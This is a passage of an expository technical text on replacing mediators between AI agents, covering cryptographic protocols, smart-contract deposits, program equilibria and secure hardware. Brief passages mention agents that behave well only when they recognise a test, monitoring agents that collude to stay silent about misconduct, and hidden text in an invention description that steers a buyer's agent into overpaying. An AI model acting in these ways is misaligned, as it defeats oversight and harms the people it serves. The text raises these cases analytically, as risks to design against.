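The preparer learns its move before the chooser does, so it might stop the protocol after hearing "give way". Cryptographers normally have no remedy for early stopping in two-party protocols. Here, though, both agents must still move when the loading bay opens at nine, so the chooser can punish the preparer by daring. The preparer's best response is then to give way and earn 2, less than the 14/3 it would have earned on average by continuing. Dodis and colleagues prove that in every correlated equilibrium, following the advice gives an agent an expected payoff at least as high as the best it could secure against the harshest punishment. The protocol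 is therefore a computational Nash equilibrium with the mediator's payoffs.

Replacing the mediator does require fairly strong cryptography. Gradwohl and colleagues showed that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, are enough for a public lottery among equilibria, and Hubáček and colleagues showed that some such lotteries require them. They also proved that, for one game of chicken, any protocol achieving the best equal payoffs could be converted into oblivious transfer, which delivers a message half the time without the sender learning whether it arrived. The even draw from three outcomes is a little like this. An agent told to dare knows the other's instruction, but an agent told to give way does not. The other agent can't always tell which instruction the first one received.

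### Mediators that two agents can't replace without empty threats

Daring is a credible punishment in chicken, because an agent that expects the other to give way earns 7 by daring. In other games the harshest punishment also hurts the agent that imposes it, so a rational agent would not carry it out. Hubáček and colleagues prove that two agents can replace a mediator without such empty threats only if every piece of advice is worth at least as much to its recipient as that agent's worst Nash equilibrium. When this condition holds, the threat of playing that equilibrium is enough, and the threat is credible because neither agent would gain by deviating from the equilibrium alone.

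Some mediators fail the condition. Hubáček and colleagues build examples by giving both players the option to stay out of a game in which a mediator is useful. (Their printed recipe pays a player that stays out alone more than the worst advice does, so the player would ignore that advice. A lower payoff fixes this.) The following game has the same design, with A's payoff first:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 | B stays out |
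|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 4 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |
| A plays 2 | −10, −10 | 2, 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| A plays 3 | 7, 4 | −10, −10 | 1, 5 | 1, 1 |
| A stays out | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players stay out and earn 3. A mediator can do better by choosing uniformly at random among the six outcomes in which both play a number and neither loses 10. B then expects 4.5 whatever number the mediator recommends to it, and A averages 4. Neither player gains by disobeying, because playing any other number leads to a loss of 10 half the time and staying out alone earns only 1.

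The difficulty is that some advice is worth less to A than other advice. A expects 6 after hearing "1" and 4 after hearing "3", but only 2 after hearing "2". If A receives the advice to play 2 from a protocol, A would rather break off and have both agents stay out. B could threaten to randomise over its three numbers so that A gets at most 1. But A would respond by staying out, and B would then earn 1 by carrying out the threat, compared with 3 by staying out too.

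Dropping the bad advice doesn't help. If A never plays 2, B does better with 1 than with 2. Once B stops playing 2, A prefers 3 to 1, and so B also prefers 3 to 1. But if B plays 3, A would want to play 2 after all. If empty threats are ruled out, the two agents are stuck with a payoff of 3 each, although both would welcome the mediator.

Delivering A's advice last, when stopping the protocol can no longer hurt B, does not solve the problem, because A can still send B its entire record of the protocol just before they move. B then knows everything that A knows, so the advice no longer coordinates their moves, and the only stable way to continue is for both to stay out. Protocols that gradually reveal both pieces of advice fail for the same reason, since A can wait until they have finished. The proof assumes that the agents can still talk after the protocol ends. It would not apply if an operator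 could cut their connection at that moment, but the agents would then have to trust the operator.

### How many agents can replace a mediator

Larger groups can hide information from some members while others hold it, so they need less cryptography and fewer threats. Abraham and colleagues work out how many agents are enough to turn any (k,t)-robust equilibrium with a mediator into one without. As before, k limits the size of a rational coalition and t the number of agents with unknown aims. A punishment strategy here must work even if all k + t of them ignore it. An approximate implementation leaves a small chance of error or a small gain from deviating. The last column gives the number of agents when k and t are both 1:

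| Agents needed | Assumptions | Result | k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | Private lines between agents | Exact, within a fixed time | 7 |
| More than 2k + 3t | Also a punishment strategy and known payoffs | Exact, but with no fixed time limit | 6 |
| More than 2k + 2t | Private lines and a broadcast channel | Approximate, in a time that doesn't depend on the payoffs | 5 |
| More than k + 3t | Private lines and cryptography | Approximate, in a time that may depend on the payoffs | 5 |
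| More than k + t | Also a public-key infrastructure | Approximate, in a time that may depend on the payoffs | 3 or 4 |

A public-key infrastructure is a trusted record of which public key belongs to which agent. Dodis and colleagues solved the case of two agents with cryptography, where k = 1 and t = 0, so the number of agents exceeds k + 3t = 1.

Most of these numbers come from counting shares. Suppose the agents draw the advice by multiparty computation on shared secrets, and one agent is rational and one is malicious. These two may pool their shares, so a secret must stay hidden from any two agents. The shares therefore lie on a quadratic curve, which takes three points to determine.

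If up to two of seven agents lie about their shares, the true curve still passes through at least five of the seven points. Two different quadratics meet at no more than two points, so a false curve can pass through at most four points, two honest shares and the two false ones. The honest agents can therefore always find the true curve. Since lying achieves nothing, they need no punishment strategy and don't have to know anyone's payoffs.

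With six agents, two liars can produce a tie, in which a true and a false curve each pass through four points. If only one agent lies, the true curve passes through five points and a false one through at most three, so the malicious agent can do no damage alone. If no curve passes through at least five points, the others know that the rational agent has lied too. They can't recover the secret, but they can punish. This deters the rational agent only if the punishment outweighs what it could gain, so the designer has to know the payoffs.

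Five agents can't even rely on noticing that a secret is false, because two liars can make a false curve pass through four of the five points. This looks exactly as it would if the false secret were real and one agent had lied. To prevent this, the agents can attach a check to each share, as Kol and Naor did for entries on their lists, and use a broadcast channel so that everyone hears the same announcements. A forged share then has only a tiny probability of escaping detection, and the three honest shares determine the curve. Alternatively, five agents can use cryptography to set up their own public-key infrastructure as they go.

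With three or four agents, at most two are certain to be honest, so the honest ones can't recover the secret if the rest stop sending messages. The protocol therefore needs the methods of the previous section, which make it unprofitable to stop early. It also needs the public-key infrastructure from the start. Without it, an agent can tell two others different things, and neither can prove to the other what it was told.

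Replacing the mediator can also let agents communicate when they previously could not. Abraham and colleagues describe a game in which one player can pass and earn 1, or bet on another player's private bit and either win or lose 5. While the players can't talk, passing is stable even against coalitions of three. Once they can talk, the player with the bit reveals it, the bettor earns 5, and the informant and a third member of the coalition also do better on average. No cheap-talk protocol could preserve such an equilibrium, so the thresholds cover only equilibria that remain stable when coalition members can talk. A designer who relies on a mediator to keep agents apart should check that the equilibrium meets this condition before removing the mediator.

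### How agreement problems set the limits

Most proofs that fewer agents are not enough come from Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing. Each agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and the honest agents must settle on the same value. If they all start with the same value, they must settle on that one. A mediator can easily solve the problem by collecting the values and announcing the majority. Without a mediator, three agents can't solve it if one of them may be malicious.

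To see why, suppose agents A, B and C had a protocol that worked. Take two copies of each and connect the six in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, so that each copy talks only to its two neighbours. The first three start with 0 and the second three with 1. Any two neighbours see exactly what they would see in a group of three whose third member was malicious and imitated the other four copies, so the protocol must work for every neighbouring pair. The first B and C both start with 0, so they settle on 0, and the second A and B both start with 1, so they settle on 1. But the first C and the second A are also neighbours, so they would have to settle on the same value.

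Abraham and colleagues turn this into a statement about payoffs by designing a game that rewards sabotage only when it succeeds. Each of three players receives a random bit and declares itself good or bad, and a good player also names a bit. Suppose at least two good players name the same bit and, if they all received the same bit, it is the one they name. Then the players who named it earn 1 and everyone else earns 0. Otherwise, good players earn 0 and bad players earn 16. With a mediator that announces the majority bit, all three players are good and earn 1, and a lone bad player would earn 0.

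A cheap-talk protocol that replaced this mediator would also solve Byzantine agreement. No protocol can do that, so for any protocol, some player can make it fail with probability at least 1/6. If that player declares itself bad and tries to make the protocol fail, it earns at least 16/6 (about 2.67) on average instead of 1. The protocol is therefore not an equilibrium, and the gain is too large to treat as a small error. For larger groups, Abraham and colleagues divide the agents into three blocks and treat each block as a single player.

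The limit for five agents without broadcast or cryptography uses a variant in which honest agents may announce that they have detected cheating. The rational agent corresponds to a cheater that fears detection, and the malicious agent to one that doesn't care about being detected.

With fewer than seven agents, the protocol can't have a fixed time limit, because punishment stops working once everyone knows the protocol is about to end. This is a last-round argument like the ones about secret sharing. This argument exposed an error in Ben-Porath's earlier construction for three players, which ran for a fixed number of rounds. The proof of the 2k + 2t limit without cryptography generalises the argument about two agents that share a transcript.

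The lower bounds are all worst-case. They show that with too few agents, some mediator cannot be replaced, but a particular mediator may be replaceable with fewer agents than the bounds require. For example, if five agents only need a public lottery, the table is not a reason to add two more.

### Removing empty threats in larger groups

The thresholds so far guarantee only a form of Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that more than 3k agents can replace a mediator without empty threats if at most k rational agents collude and none are malicious. When nobody colludes (k = 1), four agents are enough, while the best earlier result required five.

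The proof depends on what a coalition believes when it receives a message that the protocol could not have produced. The proof assumes that the coalition's beliefs are what the paper calls paranoid: it believes that the others misbehaved only towards its own members and are still being truthful among themselves. With more than 3k agents, the others could then correct any lies the coalition tells, so the coalition believes that it can't stop them and has nothing to gain by trying.

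Sequential equilibrium requires beliefs to be consistent with the strategies, but not to be the most natural ones. An AI agent that receives a garbled message may reasonably conclude that the network is faulty and that everyone has received garbage. Its best response could then be something other than complying, so a designer can't assume that an agent will comply after an error just because the theorem shows that complying can be rational.

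### Messages that may arrive late

The results above assume that agents communicate in rounds and that every message arrives before the next round begins. On the internet, an agent that hears nothing can't tell whether the sender is silent or the message is slow. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that more than 4k + 4t agents can exactly replace a mediator under these conditions. When k and t are both 1, this raises the number of agents from seven to nine.

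The share count explains this too. Seven agents needed all seven shares to correct for two false ones. If two agents may never send anything, the others can't safely wait for more than n − 2 shares, so it takes nine agents to guarantee seven. If the agents accept a small error, n only has to exceed 3k + 3t, so seven agents are enough here. With a punishment strategy and known payoffs, eight are enough for an exact result and six for an approximate one.

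Late messages also change what stability means. Nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to every possible pattern of delays, so Abraham and colleagues require the strategies to be an equilibrium under every pattern in which each message eventually arrives. They must also specify what happens if an agent waits forever. One option is to let each agent leave a kind of will, an instruction that someone carries out if the conversation never ends. This instruction can specify the punishment. The other option is for the rules of the game to fix a default move, which helps only if that move is itself a punishment.

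Software agents usually have timeouts, and the action an agent takes after a timeout serves as its default move. If a delivery agent gives way whenever the protocol stalls, the other agent can stall on purpose and then dare. A default of daring would deter this, but the agents would occasionally collide when the network really had failed. For coalitions of up to k agents, none of them malicious, *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* shows that more than 4k agents can replace the mediator on an asynchronous network without relying on empty threats, and it reports that this matches a 2023 lower bound by Geffner and Halpern.

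### Probabilities that no list can produce

A uniform draw from a finite list can produce only rational probabilities, such as ⅔ or ¼, and not √2/2. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) gives a construction for five or more players that also covers irrational probabilities.

Suppose the agents want one outcome with probability √2/2, about 0.707, and another the rest of the time. They can use two lists, one that gives the first outcome three times in four and another that gives it one time in four, and pick the first list with probability √2 − ½, about 0.914. But an agent that learned which list was in use would revise its expectations and might stop obeying.

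In Wang's construction, three players prepare the lists and encrypt all the advice. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into labelled pieces, each standing for a list. Every player then sends a random number to the other two, who add the numbers, keep the fractional part of the sum, and see which piece it falls in. A second joint draw selects an entry, and these two players deliver the encrypted advice, which they can't read. Each player gets at least three copies of its own advice, so one false copy can't mislead it.

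The random numbers have to be exact real numbers with infinitely many digits, which no program can send. The list also contains dummy entries that hide its structure. If the draw lands on one, the players repeat the last step, so the number of repetitions has no fixed limit. A fraction that matches √2/2 to a hundred binary places would work just as well for agents that ignore negligible gains. The construction settles a question about exact equilibria and has little bearing on software.

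### Where the trust goes

Replacing the mediator with a protocol arguably moves trust rather than removing it. The agents no longer depend on a mediator, but they depend on private lines that nobody can intercept, and the smallest groups also depend on whoever runs the public-key infrastructure. Three negotiating companies could simply hire an auditing firm to mediate.

Abraham and colleagues raise this objection and accept that it is true. They reply that on the internet, where alliances keep shifting, a new group may not have time to find and hire a mediator that all its members trust. They also expect that people who want to collaborate may find private lines and a public-key infrastructure more trustworthy and easier to work with than an intermediary.

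The reply is convincing when the same infrastructure serves many groups, partly because the keeper of a key record has less power than a mediator. A mediator sees every private input and can bias every random draw, while the keeper only vouches for which key belongs to whom and can't read the agents' encrypted messages if they generate their own secret keys. The keeper can still do serious damage by registering a false key, but this may leave signed evidence that the agents can later compare.

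For AI agents, the assumption of private lines may be the less likely one to hold. If all seven agents run on one company's servers, that company can read their shares in transit and reconstruct the draw. It has as much access to their secrets as a mediator would, though nobody chose it as one. Encrypting the messages doesn't help if the company can inspect the memory that holds the secret keys.

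The infrastructure must also ensure that different keys belong to different owners. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* points out that one person can maintain several identities on a blockchain. Someone who registers three of the seven agents under different names forms a coalition of three, and the guarantee for k = t = 1 no longer applies. A smart contract, a program that a blockchain runs, can do some of the mediator's work, but it can't detect whether two keys have the same owner.

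## Enforcing agreements with deposits, readable code and secure hardware

A mediator's advice, or a protocol that replaces the mediator, works only if obeying is each agent's best choice. This rules out many good outcomes. In the loading-bay game, for example, a mediator could get the two firms only 5.25 each. They would earn 6 each if both gave way every morning, but then either firm could earn 7 by refusing to give way, leaving the other with 2.

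To earn 6 each, the firms have to make a promise binding. They could pay deposits that they lose by breaking it, submit programs that read each other before acting, or hand the decision to secure hardware that neither firm controls. These methods differ mainly in what information the enforcer needs. A contract that holds deposits doesn't need access to the game, as long as the firms can see each other's moves. With readable code, each program has to read the code that the other will actually run. Secure hardware has access to everything, including the secrets, so both firms have to trust it.

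### Deposits that the other player can burn

Hubáček and Yeo (2026), in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, use a smart contract that never learns how the game went. They consider it unrealistic to expect a program on a blockchain to know what happened at a real loading bay, so the players report on each other:

1. Both players pay a deposit into the contract and agree on three times.
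2. At the first time, the contract draws a joint action at random and publishes it.
3. At the second time, the players make their moves in the game.
4. At the third time, both players simultaneously send the contract one bit, which confirms or denies that the other player followed the published action.
5. The contract returns a player's deposit if the other player confirmed, and destroys ("burns") it otherwise.

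The advice can be public because the players obey to protect their deposits, and not because they are unsure what the other will do. Player i's deposit is

dᵢ = (i's highest payoff anywhere in the game) − (i's lowest payoff under any action the contract may draw) + 1.

The highest payoff in the loading-bay game is 7. If the contract may draw any of the three outcomes that avoid a collision, the lowest payoff is 2 and each firm deposits 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. If the contract always tells both firms to give way, the lowest payoff is 6 and the deposit is only 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. A firm that dares then ends up with 7 − 2 = 5 instead of 6. (The paper's own example has each player deposit 10, more than its formula requires.)

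The formula sets a larger deposit than this game requires. No firm can gain more than 1 by deviating alone, so any deposit above 1 would make that unprofitable. With the formula, the designer doesn't have to work out who has a reason to deviate after each possible draw, but more money is locked up.

A complaint burns only the accused player's deposit. If it burned both players' deposits, the victim would lose money by complaining, so a cheater could expect the victim not to complain.

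The contract is vulnerable because it relies on the players' reports. A player's report affects only the other player's deposit, so the player does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is every other pattern of reports. Hubáček and Yeo suggest that a reputation system would give players a reason to be honest. Without one, a firm might file a false complaint to burn a competitor's deposit, and the contract has no way to detect it.

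### Renegotiation and bribes

Because the contract accepts whatever both players confirm, they can agree to ignore its advice. If it drew the collision, both firms would earn more by giving way and confirming each other. Hubáček and Yeo therefore let the contract draw only Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning those in which no change would help one player without hurting another. All three outcomes that avoid a collision qualify. A firm due to earn 2 while the other earns 7 would like to switch to 6 each, but the other would lose 1 and refuse. They prove that with this restriction, obeying the draw and reporting honestly is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the players have no reason to renegotiate.

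Their definition of renegotiation covers only players who have complied so far, so it misses a deal that a cheat could offer. Suppose two firms each deposited 2 and both should have given way, but one dared. The cheat has earned 7 and is about to lose its deposit. The victim has earned 2 and gains nothing by complaining. If the cheat pays the victim ½ for a confirmation, the cheat ends up with 6½ and the victim with 2½, so cheating is profitable.

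A larger deposit makes this deal less attractive, because the victim can ask for more. If the two split the rescued deposit evenly, the cheat pays half of it, so the deposit must be more than twice the gain from cheating to deter it. The gain here is 1, so a deposit of 2 is just too small, but 2½ would be enough.

### Extortion

A player can also use its power over the other's deposit to extort money. After both have played honestly, it could demand a payment and threaten to burn the other's deposit by denying that the other complied. This threat is weak on its own, because the extortioner could take the payment and burn the deposit anyway, so the victim has no reason to pay. But the extortioner can make the threat binding with a second smart contract, in which it locks up more of its own money than it demands. It gets this money back only if it confirms that the victim complied when the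 victim pays, and burns the deposit when the victim refuses.

The victim can then use the locked money to threaten the extortioner in return. The extortioner can't recover it until the victim responds, so the victim can make a matching demand and lock up a matching sum. Hubáček and Yeo show that an extortioner with no more money than the victim runs out of money for new threats first and has to give in.

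The protocol is therefore safe from extortion if the contract draws only outcomes that pay both players equally, such as 6 each. The proof also assumes that the players meet only once, have no money beyond their deposits and their payoffs from the game, and can't hide their identities. Finally, it assumes that courts will act on the public evidence that an extortion contract leaves.

If the contract draws 2 for one firm and 7 for the other, then without the courts the richer firm could demand everything the poorer one has, and the poorer one couldn't afford a counter-threat. If going to court costs ½, the richer firm can't demand more than ½, because the poorer one would rather sue.

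The assumption about money is hard to accept for AI agents, because their owners can usually add funds. Equal payoffs in the game don't help much if one owner is far richer. A small deposit does help, because it limits what the victim would pay to save the deposit. This is another reason to draw only the outcome that pays 6 each.

Both reports have to arrive at the same time, because a player that has already confirmed can no longer threaten anything. For networks that can't guarantee simultaneous messages, Hubáček and Yeo propose that each player encrypt its report and lock the key in a time-lock puzzle. Solving the puzzle takes a known number of steps, and using more computers doesn't make it faster. Neither player can read the other's report before the deadline, and the contract can open both afterwards even if a player refuses to send its key. This method requires extra computation from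 the contract.

The contract also needs random numbers that the players can't influence, and the paper proposes taking them from a public source such as the one run by NIST, the US standards agency. The protocol relies on two trusted outsiders, the source of random numbers and the courts, although the paper describes it as having none. A contract that always has both firms give way at least needs no random numbers.

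### When binding promises make things worse

The power to make binding promises can hurt a group even without extortion. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on another version of Chicken, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

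The players' total payoff is highest when only player 2 goes straight. Suppose player 1 makes a binding promise to pay player 2 20 units if only player 2 goes straight. Swerving when player 2 goes straight would then give player 1 −19, which is worse than a crash. Player 1 will therefore go straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 does best to swerve. The promise raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 2 without player 1 ever paying the 20, but it lowers the total from 3 to 2.

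As a remedy, Geffner and colleagues propose letting players make promises only in small steps and letting any player end the promising after each step. In another of their games, the only equilibrium pays both players 0, although a different outcome would pay them 10 and −3. Player 1 promises to pay player 2 one unit if that outcome occurs, and adds another unit in each of five more rounds, until the outcome is worth 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, both return to the original equilibrium, which is still an equilibrium because no single promise is large enough to change that.

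### Programs that read each other

Players who cheat lose their deposits only after they have cheated. Programs that read each other's code can instead make cooperation conditional in advance, so that a player who plans to cheat never receives any cooperation.

Suppose two lift firms each hold maintenance records that would help the other. If both share, each earns 3, and if neither does, each earns 1. If only one shares, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the firms choose once and simultaneously, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to withhold their records.

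Now suppose each firm submits a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other's code as input. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example uses a program called CliqueBot, which shares if the other program's code is identical to its own and withholds otherwise. If both firms submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. A firm that submits anything else faces a program that withholds, so it earns at most 1. The firms therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, without deposits or courts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows that language models can already write programs for such games.

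Exact matching is fragile because any difference in the code, even a harmless one, leads to defection. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. Two AI agents could stop cooperating because their owners installed an update on different days. A list of acceptable programs helps only with programs that someone thought to include.

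### Checking behaviour instead of text

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) have programs reason about code instead of comparing it. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

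Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. By design, a proof that two FairBots cooperate would cause them to cooperate. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so the proof exists, and both programs find it. This also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

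Real programs have to stop searching for a proof at some point, and the outcome can depend on what they do then. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies two programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and the paper uses this symmetry to prove that the two always make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects. With the lift firms' payoffs, DupocBot would earn 5 and CupodBot nothing. A designer should therefore make an agent cooperate only after it finds evidence that the other will cooperate, rather than cooperate by default until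 it finds evidence that the other will defect.

A program could also run the other program to see what it does, but if both try this, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. With ε at 0.05, two such programs run each other about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperates immediately, and every level above then copies it. Against a lift firm that always withholds, the program earns only slightly less, 0.95 on average instead of 1.

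With three players, each program has to run two others. At the same ε, each run starts an average of 1.9 more runs, so the runs multiply, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) compare to a hydra in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With two players, at least, the firms don't have to agree on a method in advance, because *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs based on proofs and programs based on simulation cooperate with each other.

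### When readable code proves nothing

These results assume that the program a player reads is the one that will run. Duclaux and colleagues also study players who see only part of each other's programs. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The lift firms would then both withhold their records.

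This is a serious obstacle for AI agents. An agent's code often just calls a language model on its owner's server, and if the owner can swap the model without changing the code, reading the code reveals nothing useful. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that recognises a test can cooperate during it and defect afterwards. Even with the full model available, proving what a large neural network will do may take an impractical number of steps.

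Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, adapt the idea to agents that consist of numerical parameters. In their simplest model, a player's probability of cooperating rises with its own parameter and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. A player that raises its parameter cooperates more, which is costly, but also makes the other player cooperate more. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Players that start out equally likely to cooperate or defect, and then adjust their parameters selfishly, at first move towards cooperation if γ exceeds

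(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

For the lift firms this is (5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 5 − 1 − 0) = 3/7. However, the rules fix γ in this model, and a selfish owner would stop its agent from responding to the other's parameter if it could. Todorov and colleagues also assume each player can read all of the other's parameters.

Cooperation between agents is sometimes dangerous. Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI agents that people assign to check on one another. If each agent can verify that the other will stay silent about misconduct, both can safely stay silent. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation, so people who rely on agents to report each other have a reason to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

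Another drawback of readable code is that it exposes any private information the program contains. A bidding program for a lift firm contains the firm's cost or a way to calculate it, so a rival that reads the program learns the cost, which the sealed bid was meant to hide.

### Selling an invention without showing it

A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs code sealed off from the hardware's owner and can attest which code it is running. Two programs inside the same environment could read each other without revealing anything to their owners, and each owner could check that the published program was the one running.

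*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this hardware to the sale of a secret invention. A buyer can't tell what the invention is worth without seeing it, but once it has seen it, it no longer needs to pay. This is known as Arrow's disclosure problem, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with a buyer's investment and $200,000 to an inventor working alone. If the buyer can simply take whatever it sees, the inventor shows it nothing, and they miss out on a gain of $800,000. A non-disclosure agreement lets the inventor sue, but the inventor would have to detect the misuse and prove it.

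In the NDAI proposal, AI agents handle the sale:

1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
2. Inside the sealed environment, the inventor's agent shows the buyer's agent the whole invention.
3. The agents bargain until they agree on a price or one of them leaves.
4. If they agree, the environment releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together. Otherwise it deletes everything.

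The agents split the $800,000 gain evenly, so the price is $600,000, which is the $200,000 the inventor could have earned alone plus half the gain. In general, if the inventor alone could realise a fraction α₀ of the value, its share is θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the invention has certain properties, but the buyer would have to know which ones to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and ends up with an elephant. Proving even one property can reveal too much, because just knowing that something is possible may help a competitor.

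### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Secure hardware sometimes fails, and the companies that run it could break into it themselves. Stephenson and colleagues therefore use secret sharing to divide the secret among several providers, with a threshold of k. If k providers collude to steal a secret worth ω, each gains ω/k. Let pₖ be the probability that someone detects the theft, and C the penalty for each provider. As in the earlier deterrence calculation, the theft is unprofitable if

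ω ≤ k × pₖ × C/(1 − pₖ).

In their example, any three of five providers can recover the secret. The chance of detecting a breach at one provider is only 0.5%, but they assume that conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the chance for three colluding providers to 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. The system can then protect a secret worth up to about 0.138 × C. They suppose that a provider caught stealing would lose its whole secure-computing business, which they value at $7.5 billion, so C is $7.5 billion and the limit is about $1 billion. An inventor with a more valuable secret would reveal only a part worth that much.

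The threshold depends heavily on these guesses. If conspiracies attract no extra attention, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.995³, about 1.5%, and the threshold falls to about $340 million. If a provider that is caught loses only a tenth of its business, the original threshold falls to about $100 million. The threshold also has to cover the total value of everything one breach would expose, as with a decryption key that protects many auctions, so $1 billion would not be enough for a hundred inventions worth $50 million each.

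### Agents that pay the wrong price

AI agents make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues add a random error to the price that the buyer's agent offers. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth any amount up to $1 million, and the inventor's share is 60%. If the agent makes no errors, the buyer gains $200,000 on average. If the agent's offers are off by up to $400,000 in either direction, the inventor's agent rejects every offer that is too low, so half the deals fail. In the other half, the buyer overpays by $200,000 on average, which cancels its gain.

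A budget cap limits the damage from errors. If the buyer's agent can't spend more than $600,000, which is the right price for the most valuable invention, the buyer still gains about $22,000 on average. The buyer breaks even only when the errors can be as large as $600,000.

The paper claims that the arrangement preserves most of the gains from trade even when agents make frequent errors. But in its model, half of all deals fail however small the errors are, because the inventor's agent rejects any offer that is even a dollar too low. A buyer with a fairly accurate agent can avoid these failures by offering a little extra. If errors never exceed $20,000, adding $20,000 to every offer saves all the deals and raises the buyer's average gain from about $95,000 to about $180,000.

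Deliberate manipulation is a bigger problem than random error. A dishonest inventor could describe a worthless invention and hide text in the description telling the buyer's agent to pay as much as it can. The agent would then spend the full $600,000 every time, and the sealed environment would keep the buyer from noticing before the money was gone. The buyer should therefore set the cap at an amount it can afford to lose.

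### Comparing the three methods

| | Deposits | Readable code | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the enforcer must observe | Only the players' reports, but the players must see each other's moves | The code that the other player will really run | The invention, the offers and the payment |
| Main assumptions | Honest reports, known identities, similar wealth and working courts | Nobody can swap the program unnoticed, and proofs or simulations finish in time | Breaches are hard and detectable, and the agents judge value well |
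| Main costs | Locked-up money, and honest players' deposits lost to false complaints | Exposed secrets and heavy computation | Fees to providers, failed deals and overpayment |
| Signs of failure | One-sided complaints, or payments between players just before they report | Defection after a harmless update, or actions that don't match the published code | Failed attestations, repeated payments at the cap, or rejected buyers who launch similar products |

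Side channels are the hardest failures to spot. They are physical effects, such as computation time or power use, that can reveal the data inside a sealed environment. An attacker who only measures them may leave no trace in the hardware's logs. If so, the probability of detection is close to zero, and penalties can protect only secrets worth almost nothing. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend further protection against physical access.

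All three methods also fail to verify facts outside their own systems. The deposit contract can't detect which firm dared at the loading bay. A program can share maintenance records, but the other program can't check whether they are accurate. A sealed environment can simulate an invention but can't check whether it works in a factory, or whether the inventor has already sold it to someone else. The contract or the hardware could hold back part of the payment until an independent inspector had examined the facts and sent a signed report. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and a dishonest player would have a reason to offer a bribe.

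## Measuring what agents leak and how much harm it allows

Even a perfectly secure protocol has to release an output, and in the lift auction the winning price was enough to reveal the winner's cost. The analyst therefore needs to know how much an output reveals and what its recipient could do with that knowledge.

### Three measures that disagree

Suppose a lift firm's cost is equally likely to be any of eight values, from $60,000 to $95,000 in steps of $5,000. The firm can choose between two negotiating agents. The careless agent reveals the exact cost in a quarter of its negotiations and nothing in the rest. The rounding agent always reveals whether the cost is below $80,000, and nothing else.

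Shannon leakage is H(X) − H(X|Y), the drop in uncertainty calculated earlier for an agent's opening offer. Eight equally likely costs give 3 bits of uncertainty. The careless agent leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and all 3 bits otherwise, an average of 2.25 bits, so it leaks 0.75 bits. The rounding agent always leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so it leaks 1 bit and looks like the worse choice.

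Bayes vulnerability is the chance that an observer's best single guess at the secret is correct. Before the negotiation it is ⅛. The careless agent now looks worse, because it raises this chance to ¼ + ¾ × ⅛, or about 0.34, while the rounding agent raises it only to ¼.

A rival may not need the exact cost, or may lose money by guessing wrong. To cover such cases, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced the gain function g(w, x), a table of what each guess w is worth when the true secret is x. If the observer gives each secret x the probability π(x), the vulnerability under g is the average gain from the best guess:

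V_g(π) = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x).

After seeing an output, the observer updates the probabilities and guesses again. The system's vulnerability is the average over all possible outputs. Bayes vulnerability is the special case in which a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess is worth 0.

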